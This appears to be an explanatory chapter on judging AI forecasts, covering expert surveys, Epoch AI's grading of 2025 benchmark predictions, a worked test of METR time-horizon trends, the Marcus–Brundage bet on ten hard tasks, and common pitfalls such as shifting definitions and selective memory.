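The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do various things. Levermore (2023) gave the researchers' 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Shifting all the forecasts to be 1.5 times sooner or later would have made the score worse. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

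Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found the 2016 survey impressive until he compared it with the one from summer 2022. AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. It had reached some of the nine before the survey even took place. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the typical respondent thought this would take until 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

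Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give about the same number whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had kept giving the same number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in older forecasts, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, though the evidence is limited.

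*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116, down from 2164. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet the answers differ by about 70 years, which is more than either date moved between the surveys.

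The researchers expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it did. They predicted it would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis after three years.

More recent forecasts of benchmarks have been better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made predictions for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

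| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecasters were |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Somewhat too fast |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
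| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too slow |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Much too fast |

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, the growth rates many of them used would have given only about $19 billion. People who expected AI to advance unusually fast still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

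### Testing a trend

Since simple trends do so well against human forecasters, it makes sense to test the trends themselves. A curve that fits past data closely may still predict badly, so the test has to use data that played no part in the fit:

1. Choose a cut-off date and put all later data aside.
2. Fit each rival curve to the earlier data. Include the forecast that nothing will change.
3. Write down what each curve predicts for the following year.
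4. Compare the predictions with the data put aside, then repeat the test with a later cut-off.

METR's time horizons can serve as a rough example. The best model had a horizon of one hour in February 2025 and about 12 hours a year later. To keep the arithmetic simple, each forecast here starts from the latest measurement rather than from a fitted line:

| Forecast | February 2026, starting from February 2025 | November 2026, starting from February 2026 |
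|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours | 29 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 8 hours | 57 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours | About 40 hours |

In the first test, the four-month rate is clearly the best of the three. Seven-month doubling gives a horizon below 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval. In the second test, the two growth rates do about equally well: seven-month doubling is too low by a factor of 1.4, and four-month doubling is too high by the same factor. Both tests count strongly against a plateau, but they don't settle how fast the horizon is growing. They test the four-month rate only for someone who chose it before seeing the results.

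Human forecasters seem to have relied on the slower trend. In April and May 2026, a panel of experts predicted METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what doubling every seven months gives. On 8 May, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts had expected that much progress to take nearly eight months, and most of it was public before the survey closed.

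### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A bet makes people commit to a criterion and gives them a reason to take it seriously. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on their ten hard tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

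At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000), while Marcus needs only 9%. Brundage therefore expresses great confidence by taking the bet, but he and Marcus warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI systems can be adapted to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. With a little over a year left, the tasks stand roughly like this:

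| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | Open: plausible, but it needs a test on unseen films |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text | Probably done |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries and short biographies without obvious inventions | Probably within reach if the AI looks up its facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Open: success at a few games isn't enough |
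| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably within reach, since a program can check the citations |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents manage the length, but not reliably without bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Not done |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not done |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries almost unaided | Disputed: the mathematics of autumn 2026 is the best candidate |
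| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Close, but the judges may require 20 successes out of 20 |

These are estimates, and the judges may disagree with them. Marcus still looks more likely to win, because Brundage can lose only two tasks, and those are likely to be the books and the screenplays. He would then have to win all of the other eight, including bug-free code and scientific discovery. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast by 54 people, gave Marcus an 83% chance.

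The wording of the discovery task is open to interpretation. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges will have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a "scientific discovery", and then how much of the work people did. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that the bet also doesn't clearly require AI to succeed repeatedly, and one legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke.

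A verdict on current AI depends heavily on whether judges look at its best attempt or a typical one. In a June 2026 test on ten mathematics research problems, at least one AI system got six or seven essentially right, but Scientific American reported that the systems also produced large amounts of garbage.

The number of tasks AI completes will also be more informative than who wins the bet, because Marcus wins the same amount whether AI does seven tasks or none. If AI does seven, Brundage will have been overconfident, but anyone who expected little progress will have been wrong too.

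Bets on published figures are easier to judge. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* includes among its criteria OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion. Settling this doesn't require a panel, because OpenAI now takes in more than that every month. But revenue is very weak evidence of whether AI is intelligent or useful.

### Common faults

Definitions often change before a prediction is checked. The 2025 forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI then removed the category, so the question had no answer. On MATH, people disagreed about whether a model should be allowed to use a calculator or run code. With code, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in August 2023, far above the 69.6% that had just settled Steinhardt's forecast. Even careful forecasters change their terms. Cotra moved her median date for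 transformative AI from 2052 to 2040 partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted.

Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem, as METR found when it ran short of long tasks. Between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified may be faulty, so scores could level off at around 90%. Moving to a harder benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but they first fall to near zero, which can make it look as if AI has lost all its progress. It is safer to run both benchmarks on the same models for a while before dropping the old one.

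Almost everyone's record looks better when they remember their predictions selectively. The best way to avoid this is to list every prediction before checking any, as Brooks does on his scorecard. The annual State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts. Its *Predictions* lists 57, of which 30 were right, 8 partly right and 19 wrong. Critics can be selective too. Metaculus rejected a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were "near chance", saying the claim depended on a small subset of questions or on a questionable assumption. Metaculus was defending its own record, but anyone can repeat the calculation with all the questions included.

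A claim with no deadline, such as "AI will transform medicine" or "language models will never really understand", can never be proven wrong. Asking the speaker when they would admit to being wrong usually shows whether they are making a forecast at all. A very short deadline can make a forecast fail even though the event happens soon afterwards. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and it graded the prediction a miss shortly before spending passed that level. Asking for a probability at one, three and ten years avoids both problems, because it separates people who think something won't happen from those who think it will take longer.
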